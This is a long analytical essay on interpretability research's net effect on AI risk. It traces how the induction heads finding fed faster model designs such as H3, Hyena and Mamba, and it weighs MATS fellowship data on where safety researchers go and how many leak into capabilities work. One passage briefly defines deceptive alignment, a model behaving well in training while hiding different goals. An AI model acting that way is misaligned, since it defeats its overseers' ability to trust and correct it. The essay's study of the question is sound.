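# Talent flows and field-building in estimates of interpretability's net impact

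## What a count of interpretability's results leaves out

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No programmer chose those numbers, so even the people who built the model cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned, somewhat as an engineer might recover a program's logic from the compiled file.

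Many people take up interpretability as safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, faster or cheaper. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, pay for both. But the same explanation of how a model works can serve either purpose. A researcher who learns how a model retrieves facts from a long document might use the knowledge to detect invented answers, and a colleague might use it to build a model that retrieves facts at lower cost.

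People disagree about interpretability's net sign, meaning whether its total effect on AI risk is good or bad. The usual way to estimate it is to ask who used each finding, and for what. This captures the direct effects of using a research result, whether for safety or for capabilities. It misses second-order effects, which follow from changes the research causes in people, institutions, standing or tools. Some of those changes are deliberate results of field-building, the work funders and programme directors do to enlarge or strengthen a research field through training, recruiting, money, venues and tools.

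Either sort of effect has to be measured against what would have happened without the thing being judged. If a finding leads one team to a faster design that another team would have published three months later, the finding only brought the design forward by three months.

### A direct count: induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied a type of head that completes repeated patterns in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability that the next word is "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each word's position a record of the word before it, so the position of "sat" holds a record of "cat". At the second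 "cat", the induction head finds the position whose record matches and copies the word there into the prediction. This works even on repeated strings of random words, which means that the model has learned a small algorithm and not just a table of which words tend to go together.

The paper's larger claim was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better the more of a text it has processed. The group, at the frontier lab Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form just as in-context learning suddenly improves. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models the evidence was only correlational. Newer work has added some support. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on made-up sequences, models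 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance once the researchers switched off all induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their motive. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would let researchers address its safety problems more systematically, and they noted that dangerous behaviour might emerge abruptly during training, as in-context learning did.

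Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) soon put the finding to a different use in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, where they investigated why state space models were worse than attention-based models at predicting language. The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry a running summary forward instead, so their computation grows almost in proportion to length. Fu and colleagues tested small models on two toy tasks, and cited Olsson and colleagues for the argument that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In one task, the model must recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing gives 5%. Fu and colleagues inferred that the older designs could not reliably remember what came after a given event or compare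 symbols across a sequence, and they built a new layer, H3, with a mechanism for each. H3 scored 100% on the same task. On ordinary web text, it came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, while the better of the two older designs trailed by 3.4.

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Its design tasks came from research "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The resulting model matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less training computation.

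A direct count would record both designs as capabilities uses of a safety-motivated finding. Safety uses are harder to find. Interpretability researchers still use the result. For example, HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic's team described on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, has an "induction score" for finding induction heads in a model. But this use supports more interpretability research, and its value for safety depends on what somebody eventually does with that research.

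When people in AI safety first argued over the H3 and Hyena citations in 2023, a common view was that neither design would end up in leading models, so the episode showed a possible danger and little actual harm. *Zoology* (2023) gave that view some support. It compared 17 trained models and found that the best designs of this general family still trailed attention by up to 2.1 perplexity points. Poor recall of earlier text, the skill that the toy tasks had been chosen to improve, accounted for 82% of the gap.

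That argument is now weaker in one respect, because the line of work continued and reached large scale. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, combined H3's layout with another standard component. Their main idea was to let the model select what to keep in its summary, and they drew on the induction heads task for the intuition behind it. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) presents its design as an improvement on Mamba's successor, Mamba2. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, extended that design into Kimi Delta Attention. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention at its core, according to Kimi (2026). In October 2026, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) mentioned in passing that such designs had recently been deployed in frontier models.

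Tracing these designs back to the Anthropic paper is still a poor way to measure how much that paper mattered. Each design also draws on other work. *Gated Delta Networks*, for example, builds on an earlier model called DeltaNet as much as on Mamba2. Fu and colleagues took their other toy task, in which the model must look up the value paired with a key, from a 2016 machine learning paper unrelated to induction heads. A team without the Anthropic paper could have found the same weakness with that task alone, though it would have been less obvious, since the older designs scored 86% and 78% on it.

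In the H3 paper, Fu and colleagues also tested each model with two ordinary attention layers put back in. H3 then reached a perplexity of 19.6, and the better of the older designs reached 19.8. Without those layers, the gap had been 3.0 points. This was one test on small models, but the designs now in use at the frontier also include some form of attention, and in such hybrids the attention layers can do much of the recall that H3's special machinery was for. The citation is good evidence that interpretability influenced the designers, but much weaker evidence of how much it sped up progress.

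There is also a more general disagreement about whether a finding useful for both safety and capabilities research will mostly speed up capabilities. Some critics hold that it will, because capabilities research is easier and employs far more people. Others reply that capabilities research already has many ways to make progress and gains little from one more, while safety research has few and may gain a great deal. Both arguments concern the use of findings and largely leave out the people who read the paper and changed jobs.

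### One physicist

A hypothetical physicist in the second year of her postdoc reads the induction heads paper, rebuilds the two-head circuit on her own computer, and enjoys this more than her thesis topic. She applies to MATS, a large fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers, many of them in interpretability, and spends a summer there with a mentor. Her project becomes a workshop paper that nobody builds on, but it gets her hired onto a frontier lab's interpretability team. Two years after she left physics, the lab reorganises, and she spends the next three years on a team that makes models cheaper to run on long documents, where her understanding of attention heads is useful.

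A count of results would include her workshop paper and record no uses of it for safety or capabilities. It would leave out her five years of work, which may matter more than most papers do. Whether that work helps or harms depends on what she would have done if she had never read about induction heads, which we can't learn from her career itself.

| What she would have done for those five years | Change in years of safety research | Change in years of capabilities research |
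|---|---|---|
| Physics | +2 | +3 |
| Capabilities research | +2 | −2 |
| Other safety research | −3 | +3 |

If she would have taken a capabilities job anyway, interpretability delayed that by two years and she did safety research in the meantime, which is a gain on both counts. If she would otherwise have spent five years testing models for dangerous behaviour, it is a loss on both. The physics case could go either way, depending on how much a year of safety work is worth relative to a year of capabilities work. Her CV would be the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

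Her effect also depends on what other people would have done. MATS had a limited number of places, and if the next applicant was nearly as good, her fellowship added only the difference between them. The lab might have filled its opening on the long-document team with someone else within a month. Counting only her own working hours also misses other effects. The lab's reputation for interpretability may be why she took its offer over a better-paid one, and she may later have talked two friends from graduate school into joining her. During her fellowship, she may have cleaned up analysis code that a hundred students now use. Her old department, which used to regard AI safety as a hobby, might now let a doctoral student write a thesis on it.

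### Sorting the jobs

The table treats safety and capabilities research as separate jobs, but in practice they overlap. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, went further in January 2026, saying in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Its inventors intended it as safety work, a way to steer models where people wanted. People usually compare capabilities research to an aeroplane's engine and safety research to its steering. Kidd argued that once passengers could trust the plane to land where they wanted, more of them wanted to board, which created demand for a bigger engine.

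The only way Kidd could see for safety research to avoid any such effect before the final system is ready was to do it in a sealed laboratory with enormous resources and a staff that never leaks. Kidd has a stake in this, since MATS had some 446 alumni by then, and critics who think safety research speeds up AI would criticize many of them for it. Still, the example is fair, and Kidd did not use it to excuse the method. Kidd was evenly split on whether the method had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, partly because somebody else would probably have developed it soon afterwards. The same problem arises with H3, though H3 was a much less consequential invention.

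Taken literally, the remark would make the physicist's change of teams meaningless, because she would have been doing capabilities research all along. Kidd's other comments do not go that far. Kidd thought that interpretability researchers need to push the frontier little, if at all, because older and openly available models are good enough for most of what they do, whereas some other kinds of safety research do need the newest systems. So the jobs differ in degree, but the difference is real. This makes careers hard to count, because a job title at a frontier lab is weak evidence of what the work does, and a person can move between the two kinds of work without changing employer.

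An estimate that takes people into account has to begin with how many people enter safety research because of interpretability, and who they are. It also has to include what they would have done otherwise, including the amount of displacement, which is recruits moving into interpretability from other safety research they would otherwise have done. It should then cover where they go later, especially the leakage rate, which is the share of people drawn in through safety research who later do capabilities research. It should include effects on hiring, because a developer or startup known for interpretability may find it easier to recruit for its other work. It should also include the field's standing among academics and officials, and the shared tools that let newcomers start work without a lab's support. Finally, it has to combine all of these effects with the H3 citation in a single estimate.

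## How interpretability draws researchers into safety work

A newcomer can start interpretability research with little money and without anyone's permission. Small language models run on an ordinary computer, and some developers publish much larger ones for anyone to download. The hypothetical physicist needed only a small model to rebuild the induction circuit. She could switch off an attention head, run the model again and see within seconds whether its predictions got worse, whereas a similar test takes weeks in many experimental sciences.

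Later projects don't have to cost much more. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS budgets up to $12,000 of computing for each fellow, but that most spend far less and few have ever needed more. Those figures cover every kind of research at MATS, so low cost can't be the whole reason people choose interpretability over other safety research.

Interpretability also attracts people because a beginner can do something worthwhile in a few days. People who apply to work at MATS with Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, spend about ten hours on a small interpretability problem and present what they found. Kidd pointed out that even applicants who are turned down have something to show for it. Kidd also said that some mentors would hold it against applicants if they didn't know what deceptive alignment was (the worry that a model might behave well in training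 while hiding different goals), but that this probably matters less for interpretability. So people can enter safety research through interpretability before they have decided whether they accept the arguments for safety work.

Some researchers come for the science. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who now works on AI safety, objected when a critic compared induction heads to regex, the pattern matching that programmers use to search text. Murfet thought the way these heads complete a repeated pattern was close to modus ponens, the logical rule for concluding B from "A" and "if A then B", and that it gave some evidence that computations resembling reasoning emerge as models grow. Murfet called this "profound". Even someone who doubts the comparison can see why a mathematician would want to work on the subject.

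Finally, ordinary conferences accept the results. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), invited papers of up to four or eight pages, as well as software, negative results and explanations of existing work. A student can finish something of that size in a summer, and a supervisor with no interest in AI safety will still recognise it as a publication.

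### Olah's plan

Chris Olah had thought about most of this by 2019, when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote it after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed.

In Hubinger's account, Olah wanted to change machine learning as a whole. Most researchers made progress by trying things until benchmark scores went up, and few asked why a method worked. Olah hoped for a field in which people improved models by first understanding them. A large share of researchers would study existing models instead of building new ones, for instance by cataloguing the circuits that recur in different networks. The field could get there by converting people already in machine learning or by bringing in people from outside.

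Olah thought interpretability could appeal to existing researchers for several reasons. Only a few labs could train the largest models, and interpretability would let researchers elsewhere stay relevant. The subject was new enough that impressive results should come fairly easily for some years. It also suited people who had gone into science to understand things and got little credit for that in a field that competed on benchmark scores.

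Olah looked to neuroscience and systems biology for recruits from outside machine learning. Neuroscientists trace circuits through animal brains, and systems biologists study how large numbers of proteins interact. Olah expected their standards of evidence, familiarity with recurring patterns and research intuition to carry over, and thought these might help as much as expertise in machine learning. Olah thought the move would benefit them too, since they could get funding and would find plenty of unclaimed results. Their experiments would also be much easier, because a researcher can record every unit of an artificial network and rerun it as often as needed.

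Olah hoped researchers would use interpretability to design more accurate models, whether or not they cared about AI safety. Olah accepted that this would probably speed up capabilities research, but was willing to bet that safety would gain more, because people who know why their systems work should also have a better idea of how they fail. The bet may be sound, but it means interpretability attracts more people than it brings into safety research.

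### Distill

Career incentives discouraged researchers from working on interpretability. Employers hired and promoted machine learning researchers for conference papers, usually ones that set a new record on a standard test, rather than papers explaining existing models. Olah therefore founded Distill, an online journal for explanations, visualisations and interactive articles. It looked enough like a conventional journal that universities might count its articles as publications. Hubinger described it as an "adapter" between the old way of judging research and the new style of work.

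The Distill editors (2018) reported in *Distill Update 2018* that their journal had attracted more than a million readers in a little over a year. It had published only 12 papers, which other researchers had cited an average of 23 times each. Several articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and change the code behind a diagram. More than 6,000 readers, about 3% of those who viewed these articles, had opened a notebook. Those readers had taken a first step from reading about a network to experimenting on one, though the editors did not know how many went further.

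A volunteer editor could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with one article and then have to decide whether to reject it. In July 2021, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced that the journal would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. Burnout was one reason, but the editors, including Olah, had also stopped believing that a journal could do what they had founded it to do. They now thought that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that publication in a journal like Distill didn't persuade conservative ones. They also concluded that the main obstacle for authors had been the enormous effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skill the articles required, rather than the lack of a venue. The editors now recommended self-publication for most articles.

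Interpretability researchers did well without the journal. The induction heads paper appeared in 2022 on its team's own website, and the H3 designers drew on it within the year. Researchers who needed conventional credit could soon get it by publishing at conferences. So Olah seems to have been wrong about the need for a special journal, and the attractions he listed did not depend on one.

### How many people

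Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) provides the most useful headcount. McAleese estimated that technical safety research grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. Interpretability was among the three largest technical categories, along with the safety of language models and a miscellaneous group.

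McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents in each. The ten organisations in the interpretability category add up to 122, a fifth of the 604 then active. But each organisation has only one category. All 40 people at Anthropic are counted under interpretability, although Anthropic also does other safety research, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team is counted under miscellaneous. The first error makes the interpretability total too high and the second makes it too low, and it's hard to tell which is larger.

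The overall total is probably too low. McAleese acknowledged leaving out the many employees at large labs who do safety research some of the time. One reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had put it at 30. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, thought dozens of organisations were missing. A third noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen since the 2022 version. The reader reasoned that McAleese was presumably still missing people, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that the new version included more organisations, but that part of the rise came from a change in method.

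There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026, but submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshop give a rough idea of how the field has grown since. They rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at the 2025 meeting at more than 600.

The number of researchers has almost certainly grown more slowly than the number of submissions, because AI tools now let one person produce several papers. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one paper at the same meeting rose from 6% to 19%. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. Even after a generous allowance for all this, the field has grown a good deal,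 but the submission counts don't show that it has more than doubled in a year.

### Whether ChatGPT would have brought them anyway

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of this growth. Kidd thinks the AI safety field has grown because more people have come across AI, and that safety research "really kicked into gear" after ChatGPT, though Kidd added that this was not the only cause. If that is right, many people now in interpretability would have gone into safety research regardless of what Olah and others published.

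Application figures fit this explanation fairly well. Kidd said that applications to MATS were rising by 40 to 70% a year, and those to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, by about 370%. BlueDot teaches AI safety in general, so interpretability probably does not attract most of its applicants. But Kidd attributed BlueDot's figure partly to good advertising, which would work without ChatGPT too.

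McAleese's graphs appear to show the opposite. The number of technical safety researchers starts to climb steeply around 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT and about when Olah's team began publishing its work on circuits. But this may be an effect of the new method, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff. The graphs therefore count 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010, and 40 at Anthropic from its first year, 2021. A reader who had been around in 2015 objected that the figure for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. Because the method dates growth earlier than it happened, the graphs are a poor way to tell whether the field began to grow quickly before or after ChatGPT.

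The organisations' founding years are more reliable. Seven of the ten interpretability organisations on the list began in 2023 or 2024, and those seven account for 65 of the 122 full-time equivalents, or 53%. Among the other active organisations, those that began in 2023 or later account for about 37%. Interpretability therefore seems to have grown faster than the rest of technical safety research after ChatGPT. A general rise in interest in AI doesn't explain the difference, because it should have drawn people into every kind of safety research.

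The newcomers may instead have been going into safety research anyway, with interpretability only affecting which part of it they chose. That would be displacement, and some people in the field complain that too many junior researchers already choose interpretability. The comparison is also fragile because one startup, Goodfire, accounts for 29 of the 65. Without it, the newer organisations' share of interpretability would be 39%, about the same as elsewhere.

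The two causes are also partly linked. Kidd noted that some interpretability research became possible only with larger models, which contain coherent concepts for researchers to find. ChatGPT made many people wonder how such a system worked, and interpretability gave them a way to start finding out. A physicist who needed both to switch fields would have stayed in physics if either had been missing. An estimate that credits ChatGPT with 70% of recruits and interpretability with 30% doesn't account for such people.

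Applicants are also plentiful. Kidd estimated that the field grows by about 25% a year, far more slowly than applications. In a recent round, MATS accepted about 7% of applicants who completed the second stage. Kidd said that employers have the money to hire but struggle to find people who meet their standards. So, as with the physicist's fellowship, an extra applicant of average ability changes very little. Interpretability adds most if it attracts a few unusually able people who would otherwise not have entered the field. The headcount and submission figures can't show whether it attracts such people.

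### What the recruits would have done instead

In 2023, people in AI safety argued over whether publishing interpretability research did more harm than good. Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, supported publishing and argued that the field should also "aggressively recruit academics and their students". Murfet wrote that the people who could do technical safety research were largely the same people who could do capabilities research. Since academics and graduate students have to publish something, the choice was whether they would publish safety or capabilities research. Murfet also doubted that safety research could speed up by several orders of magnitude without redirecting a significant number of existing academics and labs to it. That shift had already begun among physicists, including students of Max Tegmark, and among Murfet's own mathematics students.

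Murfet acknowledged the drawbacks. Colleagues in the department were publishing "stacks of papers" at large machine learning conferences, much of which AI safety researchers might call capabilities work. Any who switched to interpretability would do so out of interest or because it looked likely to bring status, and they would lean towards research that served both purposes. They would also weaken the safety community's influence over what people published. Murfet still thought this better than leaving them where they were.

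The argument is strong for those colleagues because their publication records are a good guide to what they would have done next, and most claims about counterfactuals lack evidence that good. It is weaker for Murfet's mathematics students, and weaker still for the biologists in Olah's plan, who might never have worked on neural networks. As with the physicist, a move into interpretability can reduce capabilities research or add to it.

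Recruiting people into interpretability can speed up or slow down capabilities research, depending partly on what they would otherwise have done. Let *p* be the share of recruits who would otherwise have done capabilities research, and let *c* be how far a year of a recruit's interpretability research advances capabilities, as a fraction of a year of ordinary capabilities research. For every year in interpretability, each recruit then changes the total amount of capabilities research by an average of *c* − *p* years. If *c* is 0.2 and half of the recruits would have done capabilities research, each one removes 0.3 years of it on average. If only a tenth would have, each one adds 0.1 years. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that nobody fills the jobs the recruits would have taken. When a doctoral student leaves a computer vision group, the supervisor will often take on another,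 so the true reduction is smaller.

Conference papers provide some indirect evidence about *p*. Between 2019 and 2026, the three largest machine learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers that a language model classed as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Interpretability was the largest category, with 657. Most of the recent growth came from outside the established safety organisations. Only about 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had an identifiable link to one of these organisations or to a known safety funder. Many of the other authors are probably like Murfet's colleagues, and would otherwise have submitted a different paper to the same conferences.

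It is harder to say what MATS recruits would otherwise have done. According to Kidd, about 15% of fellows have a doctorate, 20% have not finished a first degree, and the median age is 27. Many had not yet settled into a career before interpretability drew them in. A mathematics undergraduate in 2026 might otherwise have gone on to a frontier lab, a bank or a doctorate in topology, and Murfet's premise that academics will publish one thing or the other does not cover all of these paths.

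Opponents of wide publication suggested recruiting more selectively, through invitation-only workshops for people who already cared about safety. They pointed out that a result exciting enough to attract new interpretability researchers would also reach people who design faster models, as had happened with Hyena. The workshops would probably lower *c*, since their recruits would choose projects with more care. But they would probably also lower *p*, because people who already worry about AI are less likely to have been heading for capabilities research. Murfet's case depends on reaching people these workshops would leave out.

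## Where people trained in safety research go next

A physicist might do two years of safety research before her lab's reorganisation puts her on a team that makes models cheaper to run. If many recruits follow the same path, interpretability could train people for capabilities research. No study appears to have followed interpretability researchers through their careers. The available figures come from fellowships, mainly MATS, that train people for all kinds of safety research, and they cover only the first few years.

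### How many move to capabilities research

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. (Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while control researchers try to prevent harm from systems that might not.) One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

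MATS first published that last figure as 7%. In an erratum, MATS explained that five alumni had chosen the capabilities option, but two of them had finished the programme too late to belong in the report. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding those two gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading too, because the 74 excludes several other alumni who also answered late. Including everyone would put the figure somewhat below 4.1%.

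The difference between 1.4% and 7% is only four people, so the sample size matters more than the correction. Even if the 72 people had been a random sample of a much larger group, finding one case among them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 7.5% at the 95% confidence level.

It's also debatable whether all three people were doing capabilities research. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text, and most people would call work on it capabilities research because improving it makes the model more capable. But one of the two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which sounds more like safety work. Alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally chose the alignment option, but some chose the capabilities option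 too, so two people with the same job could have given different answers.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS, rather than relying on alumni to classify themselves. Clay found that around 80% were working in AI safety. In response to a reader's question, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab without being explicitly on a safety team.

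Clay produced these figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and admitted to having no formal definition of safety work and "eyeballing it a bit". Some readers were surprised that the 80% figure was so high. Clay replied that MATS had found a similar proportion among its own alumni. That agreement is weak confirmation, because the dataset includes so many MATS profiles.

The 4.5% is only a rough guide to the leakage rate. It could include lawyers or policy advisers at frontier labs, and it leaves out anyone doing capabilities research at a startup, a university or a smaller AI company. Several of the nine fellowships also train people mainly for policy work. GovAI, which specialises in AI governance, accounts for 118 of the profiles, and few of its alumni were likely to design models. If all 30 people had come from MATS, its rate would have been 14%. That is surely too high, but the rate among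 technical researchers could still be much higher than the average across such different programmes.

The least favourable figure comes from MATS. In an online discussion of whether programmes like it contribute to capabilities research, someone speaking for MATS said that its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% of alumni work in safety, this ratio implies that about 10% work in capabilities, or around 45 of MATS's 446 alumni. After the 2024 survey, MATS had said it was tracing where each of its alumni worked, because the survey data was incomplete and this information was usually public. If the ratio comes from that work, it is probably the best of these estimates, because it does not depend on who answered a survey. But the person who gave it did not define either kind of role.

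MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An unsigned breakdown of the results lists 94% of respondents from one recent cohort under AI safety organisations and 100% under frontier labs. The two categories must overlap, and neither is defined, so readers cannot tell from these figures how many people do capabilities research.

The evidence suggests a leakage rate between 1% and 10% in the first few years, probably towards the upper end for technical researchers.

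### What the 80% includes

MATS more often publicises how many alumni stay in the field. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". A version that MATS sent to a mailing list limited the claim to people who had graduated before 2025. Kidd, speaking to The Cognitive Revolution, applied the 80% to all 446 alumni and said it included independent researchers who live on grants.

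Kidd also said that about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity. This leaves roughly 18%, or 80 people, with jobs outside safety, which could be anything from capabilities research to teaching physics. If the ratio of eight to one is right, a little over half of these people work in capabilities.

The share who stay in safety also reflects whom a programme admits. In *Best practices already exist*, the founder of another training programme, ML4Good, reported that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, and advised readers to discount the figure because of the founder's involvement. This 38% share is less than half the rate at MATS. ML4Good does not necessarily lose more people to capabilities research, since its other 250 alumni may be students or may work on something unrelated to AI. MATS takes a small fraction of its applicants, and Clay found that 15% of its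 fellows had already done another safety fellowship. Many of them would probably have worked in safety even if MATS had rejected them.

### People who didn't answer, and people who haven't left yet

About 85 alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. Alumni who had left safety research would have had less reason to reply, and those who had joined a capabilities team might have found the questions awkward. The share of all alumni doing capabilities research would have been about 6% if 10% of nonrespondents were doing it, and between 11% and 12% if 20% were.

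LinkedIn profiles avoid this problem, but Clay could find only people whose profiles mentioned their fellowship. People who moved to capabilities research might remove it, or might keep it because MATS is hard to get into, so it's unclear which way this biases the result. Clay's dataset also included current fellows, who had had little time to leave.

Short follow-up limits all of these figures. Most people who answered the 2024 survey had finished their fellowship within about the previous two years, and some within the previous year. If MATS had surveyed the physicist at that stage, she would have reported working on interpretability at a frontier lab and been counted as a success.

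Even if only a small share of recruits moves to capabilities research each year, the total can become large over time. If a constant share *h* of those who have not yet moved does so each year, and nobody moves back, the share who have moved after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Share who move each year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
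| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |

The estimates above are roughly compatible with every row, so a funder who knew only them could not tell whether a tenth or two-fifths of recruits would be in capabilities research after a decade. In reality the yearly rate would change. It might fall, because the people least committed to safety would tend to leave early, or rise, because researchers become more valuable to frontier labs as they gain experience.

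There is some evidence that few alumni leave early on because few have the chance. MATS followed up a small group of fellows from the spring 2024 extension of its programme. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 17% had not found a job by December, and 6% were building skills in industry outside AI safety. These percentages fit a group of 18, in which case the 6% is one person. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

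Those who wanted to work at a lab may have wanted a safety job there. But people who are still looking for work, or who rely on short-term grants, have not settled into a career in safety research. In the 2024 survey, one of the alumni described applying for safety jobs for years and finding short-term grants too stressful. A steady job at an AI company, even outside safety research, will be hard for such a person to turn down.

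### Whether interpretability is different

None of these figures separates interpretability from other safety research. Kidd said in January 2026 that interpretability made up 26% of the current MATS programme. If the same share applied to the 72 respondents to the 2024 survey, about 19 were interpretability researchers, and one person changing jobs would have moved their leakage rate by about five percentage points.

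Interpretability researchers may move to capabilities teams at a higher rate than other safety researchers. Some came for the science without accepting the arguments about risk, so they have less reason to refuse an interesting capabilities job. Their knowledge also transfers well to capabilities work.

On the other hand, frontier labs have their own interpretability teams, so a researcher can get a lab's salary, colleagues and computing power without giving up interpretability, whereas someone who works on more theoretical safety research might have to change subject. And a person who chose interpretability to understand neural networks may find capabilities research, which is judged by whether the model improves, dull. It's hard to say which of these considerations matters more.

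Fellowship data also omits most of the academics, who can move into capabilities research without changing jobs. One of Murfet's colleagues could publish an interpretability paper this year and a paper on faster training the next, with the same students and grant. These researchers were not selected for concern about AI risk, so they may make this move at far higher rates than MATS fellows.

### Individual careers

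Documented careers leading into safety research are easier to find than those leading out of it. Jesse Hoogland and Paul Riechers both went through MATS, and Kidd credited them with the research organisations Timaeus and Simplex. Kidd counted both organisations among the more speculative but promising bets in interpretability. The 2024 survey's entry for Timaeus included a guess that something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence without MATS, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

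Marius Hobbhahn, another alumnus, runs Apollo Research, whose work includes testing AI models for deception. A MATS advertisement quoted him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". This is a stronger claim than the one about Timaeus, and MATS had an obvious reason to publicize it. But founders can judge such claims better than anyone else, and neither claim is implausible.

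Kidd, who began in physics, finished a doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2022, took part in the MATS pilot programme, and began running MATS the same year. From 2017 to 2021, Kidd had organised a student group for effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk, so Kidd might well have entered AI safety without MATS. Kidd did not enter the field through interpretability.

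The clearest cases in the other direction are the two alumni in pretraining at Anthropic. The survey does not name them, and it is unclear whether they had worked on interpretability before. The lack of better-known examples is only weak evidence that such moves are rare. MATS has much more reason to publicise an alumnus who founds a safety organisation than one who joins a pretraining team, and people who change teams within a lab often leave no public record.

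Two other comments from the survey describe what alumni would have done without MATS. One would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% confident that doing so was a good thing. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer and thought that staying would have made them a better engineer. If both later joined a pretraining team, MATS would have added a capabilities researcher in the first case and delayed the career of someone already working in machine learning in the second.

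This difference affects how much leakage matters. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have ended up working in AI regardless, since the median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If so, some of the people who leave safety for capabilities would have worked there anyway. They may arrive with better skills and contacts, which is a real harm, but a smaller one than adding a whole researcher. The argument is more convincing for machine learning students than for physics students. It may also have weakened since then, because the share of fellows who were undergraduates rose from 10% in 2023 to 20% in Kidd's 2026 figure, and undergraduates have made fewer choices that indicate their likely careers.

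### Choosing people who worry about risk

MATS made that argument in reply to critics who thought that safety programmes were growing too fast and encouraging talented people who would end up in capabilities research. It also said that, as a safeguard, it had designed its advertising and selection to attract people who wanted to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places where people already discussed AI safety. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety and know roughly what an introductory course would teach. MATS also paid well below what a typical fellow could have earned as an industry intern, though well above academic pay.

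MATS thought it "very unlikely" that it produced even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort, but the later ratio of eight to one suggests that it has. Forty-five people would average between five and six for each of the eight cohorts that had finished by January 2026. Cohorts have grown since 2023, so the earlier ones may have stayed within MATS's expectations.

Low pay is probably the weakest part of the safeguard. It would deter someone who wanted to earn as much as possible that summer, but not someone who saw the fellowship as a way into a well-paid career. Kidd said that safety researchers at frontier labs earn the same as other staff, so even an applicant who cares only about money could find a few months on a modest stipend worthwhile. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. This may show how much they cared about AI risk,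 or how much they expected the fellowship to help their careers.

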